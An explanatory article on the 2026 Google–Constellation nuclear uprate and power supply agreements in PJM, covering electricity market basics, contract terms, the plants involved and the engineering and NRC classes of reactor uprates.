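# The 2026 Google–Constellation nuclear uprate agreement

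## Electricity, reactors and power contracts in the PJM region

The 2026 Google–Constellation nuclear uprate agreement is a pair of long-term electricity contracts that Google and the power company Constellation Energy announced on 6 October 2026. Under one, Google buys 890 megawatts of new output that Constellation will get from uprates (permanent increases in an existing reactor's output) at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Under the other, Constellation supplies 2,700 megawatts that are not tied to a particular plant. *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, by Google's head of energy and power (Corio 2026), describes the 890 megawatts as an addition to PJM, the largest grid in the United States. The new output will join the grid's common supply rather than reach Google's data centers by a private wire, and the contracts determine who pays whom for it.

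### Megawatts, megawatt-hours and reactors

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of producing electricity, much as miles per hour is a rate of covering distance. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy that one megawatt delivers in one hour. Power deals are usually described in megawatts in headlines, but the payments depend mostly on megawatt-hours.

A year has 8,760 hours, and 890 MW running through every one of them would make about 7.8 million MWh. Real plants stop now and then. The capacity factor is the share of that theoretical maximum that a plant actually produces. At 93%, a normal figure for an American reactor, the sum is:

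890 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.93 ≈ 7.25 million MWh a year

An average American home uses about 10,600 kilowatt-hours (10.6 MWh) a year, according to KTVU's *Meta inks nuclear power deal with Constellation Energy*. The new output of 7.25 million MWh a year would therefore match the use of about 684,000 homes. Capacity factors matter a lot when comparing deals. Utility Dive (2026) reported capacity factors of 34.2% for wind and 21.4% for solar in PJM during the first half of 2026. At those rates, producing the same annual output would take about 2,400 MW of wind or 3,900 MW of solar.

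In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release heat. The heat turns water to steam, either inside the reactor vessel or in a separate steam generator, depending on the design. The steam spins a turbine that drives an electrical generator, and a condenser cools the spent steam back into water. About a third of the heat becomes electricity, and the rest leaves through the plant's cooling system. Each reactor has a thermal rating, in megawatts thermal (MWt), for the heat it produces and an electrical rating, in megawatts electric (MWe), for the plant's electrical output. Power contracts use electrical megawatts. A 3,000 MWt reactor produces about 1,000 MWe.

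A nuclear plant may have more than one reactor, each called a unit. The Dresden plant in Illinois has two working units with a combined capacity of 1,845 MWe, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Constellation, Walmart sign PPA for Dresden*. The 11 reactors in the Google agreement are at six plants.

Every 18 to 24 months, the operator shuts a unit down for a few weeks to replace part of the fuel and do maintenance that can't be done while the reactor is running. These refueling outages account for much of the missing 7% in a 93% capacity factor. They are also the natural time to install large new equipment. Operators prefer to schedule them in spring and autumn, when demand is low, so summer figures tend to look better than annual ones. Constellation, for example, reported that its 21 reactors ran 98.8% of the time from June to August 2025.

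### The two things a plant sells

PJM Interconnection operates the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity markets in 13 states and Washington, D.C., a region of 67 million people. It does not own the plants or the power lines. Supply on a grid has to match demand from moment to moment, so PJM's operators instruct plants to produce more or less. Its markets determine which plants run and what their owners earn. Owners can sell two main products in these markets.

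Energy is the electricity itself, which PJM prices by the megawatt-hour. Plant owners offer their output at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, within the limits of the transmission lines. The most expensive offer needed at a given place and time sets the price that every seller there receives. A reactor costs little to run for another hour, so its owner offers a low price and runs it almost continuously. A gas or coal plant usually sets the price the owner receives.

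As a result, a reactor's owner has steady output but an income that varies with the price of energy. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), put the average energy price at $72.54 per MWh in the first half of 2026, up from $51.75 a year earlier. Selling 7.25 million MWh a year would bring in about $526 million at the higher price and about $375 million at the lower one. These are rough estimates, because prices at individual plants differ from the average. The cost of running the reactors would be nearly the same in both cases.

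Capacity is a commitment to be available to generate electricity. PJM holds an auction for it, normally about three years ahead, in which owners offer to commit plants for a given year. If PJM accepts an offer, the owner earns a fixed sum per megawatt per day, however much the plant runs, and faces penalties if the plant fails to perform in an emergency. PJM counts each plant at less than its full rating because it might be out of service when the grid is short of power.

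*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility regulator, gives the standard reason for paying power plants to be available, which is that energy sales alone may not cover their costs. Economists call this the "missing money" problem. The clearest case is a plant that the grid needs only on the few hottest days of the year. Its owner would sell too little electricity to keep it open, and the plant would then be unavailable on those days.

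A reactor earns much more from energy than from capacity. One megawatt running at a 93% capacity factor produces about 8,150 MWh a year, worth about $590,000 at the average price of early 2026. If PJM counted that megawatt in full, it would also earn about $119,000 a year in capacity payments at the latest auction's price of $325 per megawatt-day for 2028–29. The proportions are roughly similar for buyers. In a July presentation, Monitoring Analytics (2026) attributed 63.5% of the total cost of wholesale power in the first half of 2026 to energy and 17.1% to capacity. Most of the rest paid for high-voltage transmission lines.

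Power plant owners can sell energy and capacity separately, and they can sell either one outside PJM's auctions by private contract. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) notes that a buyer that has arranged its own capacity this way does not pay the auction price for it. A headline figure of "890 megawatts" therefore gives the size of the source, but not whether the buyer gets the energy, the capacity or both.

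### Merchant plants and regulated plants

For most of the twentieth century, American electric utilities owned the power plants and wires and sold electricity directly to customers, as they still do in many states. A state commission reviews what the utility spends and sets rates that cover the approved costs plus a return for investors. If the commission approves a reactor upgrade, the utility recovers the cost from its ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay those regulated rates. They pay it whether power prices then rise or fall.

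Other states ended this arrangement in the late 1990s. New Jersey's 1999 law required utilities to separate generation from transmission and delivery, and opened generation to competition, according to Lahvis and colleagues. Pennsylvania did much the same, and Illinois also restructured. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission says the state now relies on the competitive markets that PJM runs under federal oversight.

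The plants that came out of this process are merchant plants, which have no regulated customers who must cover their costs. Their owners depend on market prices and whatever contracts they can sign, and they keep any profit and bear any loss. Constellation's reactors in the Google agreement are merchant plants. According to Corio, Google also has an agreement with Georgia Power, a regulated utility, to support uprates at four reactors in Georgia.

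A private contract for a merchant plant's output does not need certain regulatory approvals that might otherwise apply, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Constellation and Meta PPA*, which covers a similar agreement. This affects how quickly two companies can make a deal. Reactor safety is regulated separately, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve any increase in a reactor's licensed heat output, whoever owns it.

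Merchant plants still affect household bills, even though no commission can add the cost of a merchant uprate to regulated rates. Retail suppliers in a restructured state buy power at PJM's prices and pass the cost on, so any rise or fall in the wholesale price eventually reaches ratepayers. Lahvis and colleagues describe New Jersey's ratepayers as "directly and fully exposed" to the results.

### How a power purchase agreement settles

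A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy a power plant's electricity or its attributes.

With physical delivery, the seller transfers ownership of a quantity of electricity to the buyer, or to the buyer's retail supplier, at an agreed point on the grid. PJM records the transfer in its accounts, and the buyer pays the contract price. The term "physical" is slightly misleading because the electricity still flows over shared lines, mixed with everyone else's.

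With financial settlement, the plant sells its energy into PJM's market, and the buyer gets power for its own buildings separately. One company then pays the other the difference between the market price and a fixed price in their contract. Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed price is $80 per MWh. The first two market prices below are the half-year averages already given, and the third is invented to show a payment in the opposite direction.

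| Market price per MWh | Settlement per MWh | Seller ends up with | Settlement on 7.25 million MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51.75 | Buyer pays seller $28.25 | $80 | $205 million to the seller |
| $72.54 | Buyer pays seller $7.46 | $80 | $54 million to the seller |
| $95.00 | Seller pays buyer $15.00 | $80 | $109 million to the buyer |

The seller always gets $80. The buyer also pays a total of $80 if it buys power for its data centers at the market price. If that price is $51.75, for instance, the buyer pays $51.75 for the electricity and $28.25 to the seller.

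In practice, the contract protects the buyer less completely than the seller. PJM sets prices by location, so a data center in one state may be paying more than a reactor in another state is earning, and the contract does not cover that difference unless the parties write it in. If the contract covers only what the plant produces, the buyer also pays the full market price during the weeks of a refueling outage, because there is no output to settle.

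Some PPAs transfer no energy. Each megawatt-hour from a reactor can carry a tradable record that it came from a carbon-free source, and a company can buy these records, called clean-energy attributes, without buying the energy. Meta's contract with Constellation for the Clinton plant in Illinois is an example. KTVU reported that Meta would buy the plant's entire output, but Foley & Lardner describes Meta as buying the attributes "rather than purchasing the energy itself". News reports often blur this distinction, so it is worth checking for each contract.

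Under a PPA, the seller gives up the chance of very high prices in return for predictable income, which matters most when it has to spend a large sum now and earn it back over decades. PJM's capacity auction fixes a price for only one year at a time, and Lahvis and colleagues conclude that one-year prices are not enough to attract investment in new capacity. A PPA can cover a much longer period. Constellation's recent contracts run for 15 to 20 years and begin between 2029 and 2032, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*.

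The buyer gets a predictable cost for a large part of its electricity and, if the contract includes the attributes, a basis for saying that its power is clean. If the plant would not have expanded without the contract, the buyer can also say that it added supply to the grid. In return, the buyer makes a long commitment. A company that agreed to $80 for twenty years would overpay if the market price settled at $50. A PPA also does not by itself keep a data center running when the grid is short of power.

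### The two companies and the demand behind the deal

Constellation is the largest operator of nuclear plants in the United States and also owns a major fleet of gas-fired plants, according to The Express Tribune's *Google enters massive 3.6-GW power deal with Constellation Energy* (2026). It expanded its gas fleet in January 2026 by completing its purchase of Calpine, a large owner of gas plants. The company says its total capacity is 55,000 MW. Some of this is outside PJM, including two reactors in New York, which has its own grid operator, for which Constellation is seeking longer licenses (Constellation, 2026).

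Constellation is also a retail supplier with about 2.5 million customer accounts, including businesses. This helps explain how it can promise Google 2,700 MW without naming a plant, since it can draw on its whole fleet and buy whatever else it needs in the market. Its promise of 890 MW, by contrast, depends on work at particular reactors. That work would add a little under 3% to the 33,500 MW of nuclear capacity that Utility Dive reports for PJM.

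Google is a customer in this market. Its data centers, the buildings full of computers that run its search, cloud and AI services, draw power day and night, and Corio attributes the agreement to their growth. Many other data centers also draw power in the region. In a report on the accuracy of its forecasts, PJM (2026) gives the data center load that utilities recorded at the July 2025 peak, which totals about 8,170 MW. More than two-thirds of that was in the Dominion zone, centered on Virginia. The true total was probably higher, since several utilities supplied no historical data. The 890 MW that Google has contracted for by the end of 2032 equals about a ninth of the recorded load.

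## What Google and Constellation agreed

The announcement of 6 October 2026 combined two electricity contracts, in which Google is the customer, with a software agreement in which Constellation is the customer. News reports often merged them, so the size of the deal appeared as 890, 2,700 or 3,590 MW depending on the outlet. World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026) gives the length of each agreement:

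| Agreement | Customer | Length | Size | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power purchase agreement | Google | 20 years | 890 MW | New output from uprates at 11 reactors |
| Energy supply agreement | Google | 15 years | 2,700 MW | Power from no particular plant |
| Technology agreement | Constellation | 5 years | No published value | Google Cloud and Gemini Enterprise |

Both power contracts rely on the shared PJM grid, with no private wire to Google's data centers.

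### The contract for new output

The 20-year power purchase agreement covers the electricity that the uprates add. *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Constellation will upgrade turbines, steam generators and digital control systems at the 11 reactors, at a cost of more than $4.3 billion. The agreement doesn't cover the reactors' existing output, which Constellation can sell elsewhere.

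Neither Google's statement nor the news coverage explains how the companies will decide how much of an uprated reactor's output is Google's. They need a rule because the meter records only the total. An uprate might, for example, raise a reactor's output from 1,100 MW to 1,180 MW. If Google buys a fixed share of the total, 80/1,180 or about 6.8%, it still gets 72 MW when the reactor runs at 90% power. If Google buys only the output above 1,100 MW, it gets nothing at 90% power, because the reactor produces 1,062 MW.

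Reports also differ on who is paying for the construction. Crain's Chicago Business, quoted in Miller's *Roundup* (2026), describes Google as "bankrolling" the upgrades. Knapp (2026), in *Google, Constellation strike 20-year nuclear power deal*, writes more cautiously that Google will "help finance" them. World Nuclear News, following the companies' account, calls the $4.3 billion an investment by Constellation. Corio also uses the word "financing" but explains that Google is the "anchor customer" whose long commitment gives Constellation the certainty it needs to invest.

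The published descriptions suggest that Constellation raises and spends the money, then earns it back from what Google pays for electricity. They don't include an advance payment from Google, though Google may have agreed to one. Without such a payment, Constellation could lose what it spent if a project failed, while Google would normally owe nothing until the extra electricity was produced.

Constellation expects to deliver the first uprate by 2028, and Corio gives the end of 2032 as the deadline for all 890 MW, so Google's purchases will grow in steps over about four years. It is unclear when the 20 years begin. If each uprate has its own 20-year term, the last term could run until 2052. If a single term begins with the first delivery in 2028, it ends in 2048, and Google gets about 16 years of power from an uprate that Constellation finishes in late 2032.

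### The six plants

Corio counts six operating plants but does not name them. Local reporting identifies five. Crain's, as quoted by Miller, lists Braidwood, Byron, LaSalle and Quad Cities in Illinois, where Constellation will spend $2 billion to add 450 MW. Knapp identifies the New Jersey plant as Salem and gives Constellation's estimate of 97 MW there. That leaves one plant in Pennsylvania, and subtracting the Illinois and New Jersey figures from the total leaves 343 MW for it.

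| State | Plants | Reactors at these plants | New output | Spending | New power arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Braidwood, Byron, LaSalle, Quad Cities | 8 | 450 MW | $2 billion | No separate date |
| New Jersey | Salem | 2 | 97 MW | Part of the remaining $2.3 billion | No separate date |
| Pennsylvania | Probably Limerick | 2 | About 343 MW (by subtraction) | Part of the remaining $2.3 billion | No separate date |
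| All three | Six plants | 12, of which 11 get uprates | 890 MW | More than $4.3 billion | 2028 to the end of 2032 |

Constellation's published list of sites includes two Pennsylvania plants, Limerick and Peach Bottom. The company is also restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island, but that reactor does not fit Corio's description of six operating plants, and Microsoft already has a contract for its power. Limerick is a better candidate than Peach Bottom, which had a large uprate in the 2010s and so has less room for another. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* also opens with a photograph of Limerick, though that is weak evidence.

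Each of the six plants has two working reactors, or 12 in total, so Constellation is leaving one out. The omitted reactor is probably not in Pennsylvania, because getting 343 MW from a single reactor of about 1,100 MW would increase its output by nearly a third, and the largest uprates normally add around 20%. The Pennsylvania increase comes to about 170 MW per reactor if spread over two, while the Illinois average is 56 MW, or 64 MW if the omitted reactor is there. Constellation is evidently planning different kinds of work at different plants.

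Salem has a complication because Constellation owns only 43% of it. Public Service Enterprise Group (PSEG), a New Jersey energy company, owns the other 57% and operates the plant. Knapp's figure of 97 MW could describe the whole plant or Constellation's part:

- If the whole plant gains 97 MW, Constellation's share is about 42 MW. Google could buy the full 97 MW only if PSEG sold its part as well. If the 890 MW includes only what Constellation owns, the Pennsylvania figure rises to about 398 MW.
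- If Constellation's share is 97 MW, the whole plant gains about 226 MW, and PSEG has another 129 MW to sell to whomever it likes. The grid would then gain more than the 890 MW in the announcement.

The same question arises at Quad Cities, where the utility MidAmerican Energy has long owned a quarter of the plant. A co-owner also has to agree to the work, or at least to how to divide its cost, before Constellation can replace a jointly owned turbine.

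Constellation may have planned some of the Illinois work before the Google deal. In 2023, it announced it would replace the main turbines at Braidwood and Byron to gain about 135 MW. It expected the first increase as early as 2026 and the full amount by 2029. In a later fact sheet, Constellation (2025) put the plan at 158 MW for $800 million. If the Google contract includes all of this, it accounts for 35% of the Illinois megawatts and 18% of the total.

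The dates suggest that some of this work may be outside the deal. The deal's first new power arrives in 2028, so a turbine that raised output in 2026 could not be part of it unless the work was late. But the fact sheet also suggests that the 2026 deals draw on an existing plan. It describes Braidwood, Byron and similar projects at other plants as adding up to one gigawatt (1,000 MW) over a decade. The 890 MW for Google and the 190 MW that Constellation sold to Amazon a week earlier come to 1,080 MW. Constellation was thus considering a program of about this size before it had these buyers, though that does not mean it had decided to pay for one.

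The companies estimate that the uprates will create about 7,200 construction jobs and "sustain" roughly 4,400 existing ones. They don't explain whether 7,200 is the peak number of people on site or a total over several years, which might count a welder who works on three refueling outages more than once. "Sustain" is also a looser claim than "save", since nobody has identified which of the 4,400 jobs would disappear without the contract.

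Illinois accounts for 4,200 of the construction jobs and 3,600 of the existing ones, according to a statement by State Senator Sue Rezin that Miller quotes. That leaves two plants in the other states with 800 existing jobs between them, compared with an average of 900 at each Illinois plant. This may be because the companies left out Salem's staff, who work for PSEG.

### The 2,700 MW supply agreement

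The larger contract adds no generating capacity. Under it, Constellation will supply Google with 2,700 MW for 15 years. Google said this power is not tied to a specific plant, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Krishnan describes the contract as covering part of Constellation's existing PJM fleet. The two descriptions are compatible if the whole fleet backs the contract and Constellation chooses how to supply the power.

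That fleet includes gas plants, so the full 3,590 MW can't accurately be described as nuclear. Only the 890 MW comes from named types of work at nuclear plants. The published descriptions don't mention a promise about clean-energy attributes, though the supply agreement may contain one.

A supply contract with no named plant also protects the buyer during refueling outages, unlike a contract for one plant's output. The seller normally has to supply replacement power at its own expense, and buyers usually pay extra for this reliability.

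Constellation says it wants the contract for revenue certainty. If Google takes 2,700 MW in every hour of the year, it buys about 23.7 million MWh. The average energy price in PJM rose by $20.79 per MWh between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and a change of that size over a full year would change the revenue from this much energy by about $490 million. A fixed price would remove most of that variation, whether prices rose or fell. Constellation also claims, according to World Nuclear News, that the income will keep existing plants economically viable "without taking resources off the grid". Proposals to connect a data center directly to a reactor, by contrast, would withdraw the reactor's output from the common supply.

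Headline figures differ depending on whether they include this second contract. Corio's statement for Google is about the 890 MW and doesn't mention the 2,700 MW. Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, also uses 890 MW, and adds Amazon's 190 MW to reach almost 1.1 GW of nuclear expansion in a week. Reuters added Google's two contracts together and reported 3,590 MW, about a quarter of it new. Crain's is the most confusing because it presents the Illinois upgrades as part of a "broader deal" for 2,700 MW, which suggests that the 2,700 MW includes the 890 MW.

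The uprates would add 890 MW of new capacity to the grid. Google's total purchases, including the 2,700 MW supply agreement, come to 3,590 MW, or about 44% of the load that utilities in PJM recorded for all companies' data centers at the July 2025 peak. That total is rough because the contracts have different lengths and the uprates arrive in stages. If each uprate gets a full 20-year term and Google takes the 2,700 MW around the clock for 15 years, the uprates would provide about 145 million MWh and the supply agreement about 355 million MWh. New output would then be 29% of the total energy.

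### Software and future projects

Under the technology agreement, Google will supply Constellation with Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and data storage, and Gemini Enterprise, which lets a business apply Google's Gemini AI models to its own documents and software. Corio writes that Constellation is putting "agentic workflows" into its core operations. In these workflows, an AI model carries out a task over several steps instead of answering one question at a time.

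Corio lists the aims as faster planning of uprates, smoother construction and better plant output. Krishnan adds cybersecurity, and describes the whole effort as an "AI for energy" blueprint. World Nuclear News also mentions lower costs for new infrastructure. The software probably has the most uses in planning, because an uprate requires extensive engineering analysis, purchasing and scheduling before work on the turbine begins. None of the descriptions involves giving an AI model control of a reactor.

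A fleet that already runs at nearly full power between refueling outages has less room to increase its output. Much of the remaining gain would have to come from shorter outages. At a 1,000 MW reactor, one extra day of operation produces 24,000 MWh, worth about $1.7 million at the average price of early 2026. That would be a real benefit if AI scheduling could achieve it at many reactors, but the example is an illustration, not a forecast by either company.

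So far, only the alliance's aims can be reported. World Nuclear News calls the alliance "expanded", which implies that the companies had worked together before, but Corio gives no figures for time or money saved in the earlier work. The new agreement is also shorter than the construction program. If its five-year term began with the announcement, it will end in October 2031, more than a year before the deadline for the last uprate.

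There is also no published value for the software contract, and no indication of whether Google made it a condition of buying the power. Because the two companies are each other's customers, a discount on one contract could offset a high price on the other. Anyone judging whether Google paid a lot would therefore need to know both prices.

The companies also agreed on a framework for evaluating new clean generation, storage and demand response across the United States, with PJM as the near-term priority. Demand response means paying or requiring customers to use less electricity when the grid is short of it. The framework commits the companies to studying projects but has no published budget or capacity, so it adds nothing to the 3,590 MW.

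### Terms the companies have not published

The most important missing number is the price, which neither Corio nor the news coverage gives for either power contract. A $10 per MWh difference would change Google's payments by about $73 million a year for the uprates once all 890 MW is running, and by about $237 million a year for the supply agreement. Over the full terms, the total would be roughly $5 billion. It is also unclear whether the prices are fixed, rise with inflation or follow the market within limits.

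The form of settlement is also unclear. The name "energy supply agreement" and Constellation's large retail business suggest that Constellation will supply the 2,700 MW to Google's sites as physical power. The PPA could use physical delivery or financial settlement. That choice, and the grid location where the companies measure the market price, will determine Google's exposure to local price differences.

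The announcement also does not specify which products Google is buying. If PJM counted all 890 MW toward capacity, that capacity would be worth about $106 million a year at the latest auction price. Google could use it to cover part of its own capacity obligation, or Constellation could sell it in the auction. It is also unclear whether Google gets the clean-energy attributes with the power.

Delays could be expensive for both companies. If all 890 MW came online a year late, Constellation would lose about $526 million in energy sales at the average price of early 2026. Google would have to buy the missing energy at the market price, unless the contract required Constellation to supply a substitute or pay compensation. Long-term contracts often include a deadline after which the buyer can leave, but the companies haven't published one.

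A 10% overrun on the construction budget would cost at least $430 million. Because these are merchant plants, the loss would fall on Constellation's shareholders unless Google has agreed to pay a higher price when costs rise. The co-owners of Salem and Quad Cities may bear part of any overrun at those plants.

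## How an uprate gets more electricity from an existing reactor

Constellation has two ways to get the 890 MW, because a plant's electrical output is the product of two numbers:

electrical output (MWe) = thermal output (MWt) × efficiency

An uprate can increase the heat a reactor produces or turn a larger share of that heat into electricity, and many projects do both. For example, a reactor that produces 3,500 MWt at 34% efficiency generates 1,190 MWe, and the other 2,310 MW of heat leaves through the cooling system. The table shows how various changes would affect this reactor.

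| Change | Heat (MWt) | Efficiency | Electricity (MWe) | Gain (MWe) | Heat left for cooling (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,500 | 34% | 1,190 | 0 | 2,310 |
| 1.6% more heat | 3,556 | 34% | 1,209 | 19 | 2,347 |
| Better turbines | 3,500 | 35% | 1,225 | 35 | 2,275 |
| Both of these | 3,556 | 35% | 1,245 | 55 | 2,311 |
| 7% more heat | 3,745 | 34% | 1,273 | 83 | 2,472 |
| 20% more heat | 4,200 | 34% | 1,428 | 238 | 2,772 |

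Raising efficiency by one percentage point adds almost twice as much electricity as producing 1.6% more heat, and it slightly reduces the heat that the cooling system has to remove. But efficiency is limited because steam in these plants reaches only about 285°C, and the condenser cools it to perhaps 35°C. Even a perfect engine working between those temperatures could convert only about 45% of the heat into work. Real turbines lose more to friction, leaks and water droplets, so an owner can hope to gain only a point or two from better equipment. Matching the last row of the table through efficiency alone would require an efficiency of almost 41%, so large uprates need more heat.

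### From the fuel to the steam

A reactor makes more heat when more uranium atoms split each second. Operators could raise the rate within hours by withdrawing control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, but the fuel would then run out before the next scheduled refueling. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants*, utilities usually load uranium that is slightly more enriched, meaning it contains more of the easily split isotope, or replace a larger share of the old fuel at each refueling.

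The next step depends on the type of reactor. Quad Cities, LaSalle and Limerick have boiling-water reactors, in which water boils inside the reactor vessel. A mixture of steam and water rises from the fuel into separators, which spin out most of the liquid. The steam then passes through the steam dryer, a large assembly of metal plates that catches the remaining droplets, and flows directly to the turbine. After an uprate, more steam passes through the same vessel, dryer and pipes.

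Byron, Braidwood and Salem have pressurized-water reactors. High pressure keeps the water around the fuel from boiling, and pumps send that water through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators. Heat crosses the tube walls into a separate supply of water at lower pressure, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. To move more heat through the same tubes, the plant needs a larger temperature difference across their walls. It can get this by running the reactor's water hotter, which reduces some of the safety margin, or by making cooler steam at lower pressure, which loses some efficiency. Steam generators with more tube surface reduce the need for either change.

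The companies list steam generators among the upgrades. Only the pressurized-water plants can receive this work, because boiling-water reactors have no steam generators. The companies haven't identified which plants will receive it.

### From the steam to the grid

Outside the reactor, the two types of plant are much alike. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual* (2012), a training text on boiling-water reactors, lists the equipment that owners most often replace or modify for a large uprate. Most of it is ordinary machinery outside the nuclear part of the plant.

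| Part | Its job | What new equipment contributes |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure turbine | Takes the steam first, at full pressure | Accepts more steam without higher reactor pressure, and wastes less of its energy |
| Moisture separator reheaters | Dry and reheat the steam between turbines | Keep droplets from slowing and eroding the next set of blades |
| Low-pressure turbines | Use the steam as it expands to a near-vacuum | Get more work from the same steam through better blades and seals |
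| Condenser | Turns spent steam back into water, which maintains the vacuum | Keeps the vacuum deep when more steam arrives |
| Condensate and feedwater pumps | Send the water back to be boiled again | Keep up with faster boiling |
| Feedwater heaters | Warm that water with steam taken from the turbines | Handle the larger flow, so the water doesn't arrive too cool |
| Generator | Turns the shaft's rotation into electricity | Carries more current through new windings |
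| Main transformers | Raise the voltage for the grid | Pass the extra power without overheating |

New turbines, a better condenser or better reheaters can each add output on their own. Larger pumps, generators and transformers mostly remove bottlenecks and would add very little without extra steam.

According to the NRC manual, every extended uprate, the NRC's class for the largest increases in heat, requires at least a new or rebuilt high-pressure turbine. An owner may therefore buy a turbine for its efficiency, its ability to take more steam, or both. Replacement parts tend to be larger and heavier, so builders often have to strengthen the floors and foundations under them.

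The companies also list digital controls, which don't generate power themselves but can make a plant more reliable and help operators run it closer to its limits. Constellation had begun this work at Limerick before the Google deal. In January, the NRC (2026) announced that Constellation could replace the analog safety controls on both reactors, but the approval did not raise their permitted heat output.

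### The NRC's three classes of uprate

A reactor's license sets the maximum heat it may produce, so the NRC classifies uprates by how much they raise that maximum. If an owner installs better turbines but keeps the heat the same, the project fits none of the classes, although companies still call it an uprate. For example, the turbine replacements that Constellation planned at Byron and Braidwood would add 135 MW. That is about 34 MW per reactor, close to the increase from a one-point efficiency gain in the first table.

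**Measurement-uncertainty recapture** adds less than 2%. Operators calculate a reactor's heat output from the flow of feedwater, the water returning to be boiled, and the heat each kilogram picks up. In the example reactor, each kilogram gains about 1.83 megajoules as it becomes steam, so 3,500 MWt corresponds to a flow of about 1.9 tonnes per second. A 1% error in measuring the flow puts the calculated power off by about 35 MWt.

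To allow for such errors, NRC rules long required owners to analyze certain accidents as if the reactor were running 2% above its licensed power. For this reactor, that means 3,570 MWt. Suppose the owner installs an ultrasonic flowmeter, which times sound pulses through the moving water, and cuts the uncertainty to 0.4%. The licensed power can then rise by 1.6%, to 3,556 MWt. If the new meter reads 0.4% low, the true power is about 3,570 MWt, which the safety analysis already covers. The reactor can make 56 MWt more heat than before because the more accurate meter lets the owner keep a smaller margin for error.

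This works only if the meter is as accurate as its maker claims. In January 2004 the NRC let the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska raise its power from 1,500 to 1,524 MWt. Westinghouse, a reactor supplier, then told the plant's owner that the ultrasonic flowmeter might not be accurate enough. In May, before the plant had used the increase, the NRC restored the old limit at the owner's request, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. According to the NRC manual, other reactors ran above their licensed power for extended periods before the plants found the error, because an uprate had changed conditions on the steam side and made the heat calculation wrong.

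**Stretch uprates** usually raise a reactor's power by 2% to 7%. They use spare capacity in the original design and mainly require changes to instrument settings, such as the readings that trigger an automatic shutdown. Owners have already carried out most of the possible stretch uprates. In its *Regulations and Guidance for Power Uprates*, the NRC says it has no specific guidance for them because it expects few more applications.

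**Extended uprates** are larger, and the NRC has approved increases of up to 20%. They usually require major changes to turbines, pumps, generators and transformers. The boundary between stretch and extended uprates depends partly on the plant. For example, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Approved Power Uprates (1977-2021)* classes a 6.3% increase at Monticello in Minnesota as extended.

Since 1977 the NRC has approved 172 uprates that added 8,000 MWe in total, an average of 47 MWe each, according to the NRC's *Powering Up*, a description of a 2026 conference session. The Google deal would equal 11% of that total, though part of its gain may come from turbine work that the count excludes. Existing US plants could probably add another 6,000 to 8,000 MW, according to an estimate from companies and analysts in The New York Times, quoted by Miller. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates*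 forecasts 32 applications, of which 20 are for extended uprates, the largest kind, 10 are for measurement uprates and two are for stretch uprates.

### Which kinds of uprate the Google deal needs

The uprates in the deal average 81 MW per reactor. The example reactor could gain that much with 6.8% more heat, or with 3.7% more heat and a one percentage point increase in efficiency, so the average gain doesn't require an extended uprate. But the work varies a lot between plants. The list of plants has become clearer since the companies announced the deal.

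In late October the US government offered Constellation a conditional loan for uprates at eight plants. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026) lists Limerick as the only one in Pennsylvania. This is strong evidence that Limerick is the sixth plant in the Google deal, but not proof, because the loan list also includes plants outside the deal and leaves out Salem. Limerick's estimated gain of 343 MW is also consistent with the total of nearly 1,100 MW for the eight plants. Subtracting 450 MW for the four Illinois plants in the Google deal, 190 MW for Calvert Cliffs and 30 MW for Clinton leaves at most about 430 MW for Limerick and Dresden together.

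Limerick would gain about 171 MW per reactor, and its reactors are close in size to the example. Getting all of that from efficiency would mean raising it from 34% to almost 39%, which is not realistic. If new turbines added one percentage point of efficiency, each reactor would still need to produce 11% more heat, or 14% more without that improvement. Both increases are well beyond a stretch uprate, so Limerick almost certainly needs an extended one. The plant accounts for 39% of the 890 MW. Constellation was preparing at least one extended uprate, because an earlier version of the NRC list includes an application the company planned for late 2026, with the plant's name withheld.

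The source of the added power in Illinois is less clear. If the deal includes all 158 MW of the turbine work at Byron and Braidwood, the four plants still need another 292 MW. Quad Cities probably can't supply much of it by making more heat, since its reactors' thermal power has already been raised by 17.8%. If 20% over the original power is a practical ceiling, each reactor could add about 56 MWt, or 19 MWe. New turbines could add to that.

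The remaining 255 MW or so could come mostly from LaSalle, which would have to produce about 11% more heat and would therefore need an extended uprate. Constellation could instead spread the increase over the six reactors at LaSalle, Byron and Braidwood, each of which would produce about 3.6% more heat. An increase of that size is within the range of a stretch uprate, but all six reactors already had 5% stretch uprates in 2000 and 2001, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's list, so a second increase might require more than new instrument settings.

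If the published 97 MW for Salem covers the whole plant, each reactor must add about 49 MW, which would take 4.1% more heat or a 1.4-percentage-point gain in efficiency. If the figure is only Constellation's share, each reactor would need roughly 9.5% more heat. Salem already had a 1.4% measurement uprate in 2001, so little more can be gained by that method.

This mix of projects could still change. World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026) reports that the loan commitment does not mean Constellation has made a final decision to go ahead with any particular uprate.

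### What limits the gain

A plant can produce only as much as its most constrained part allows. If the turbine could deliver 1,300 MW but the generator can carry only 1,250 MW, the plant can't use the last 50 MW until the owner rewinds or replaces the generator. The transformer and the heavy conductors connecting it to the generator can also limit output, because they heat up as they carry more current. Engineers check the whole plant for these limits before ordering equipment. According to the NRC manual, even neighboring reactors of the same design often need separate plans, because owners have repaired and modified them differently.

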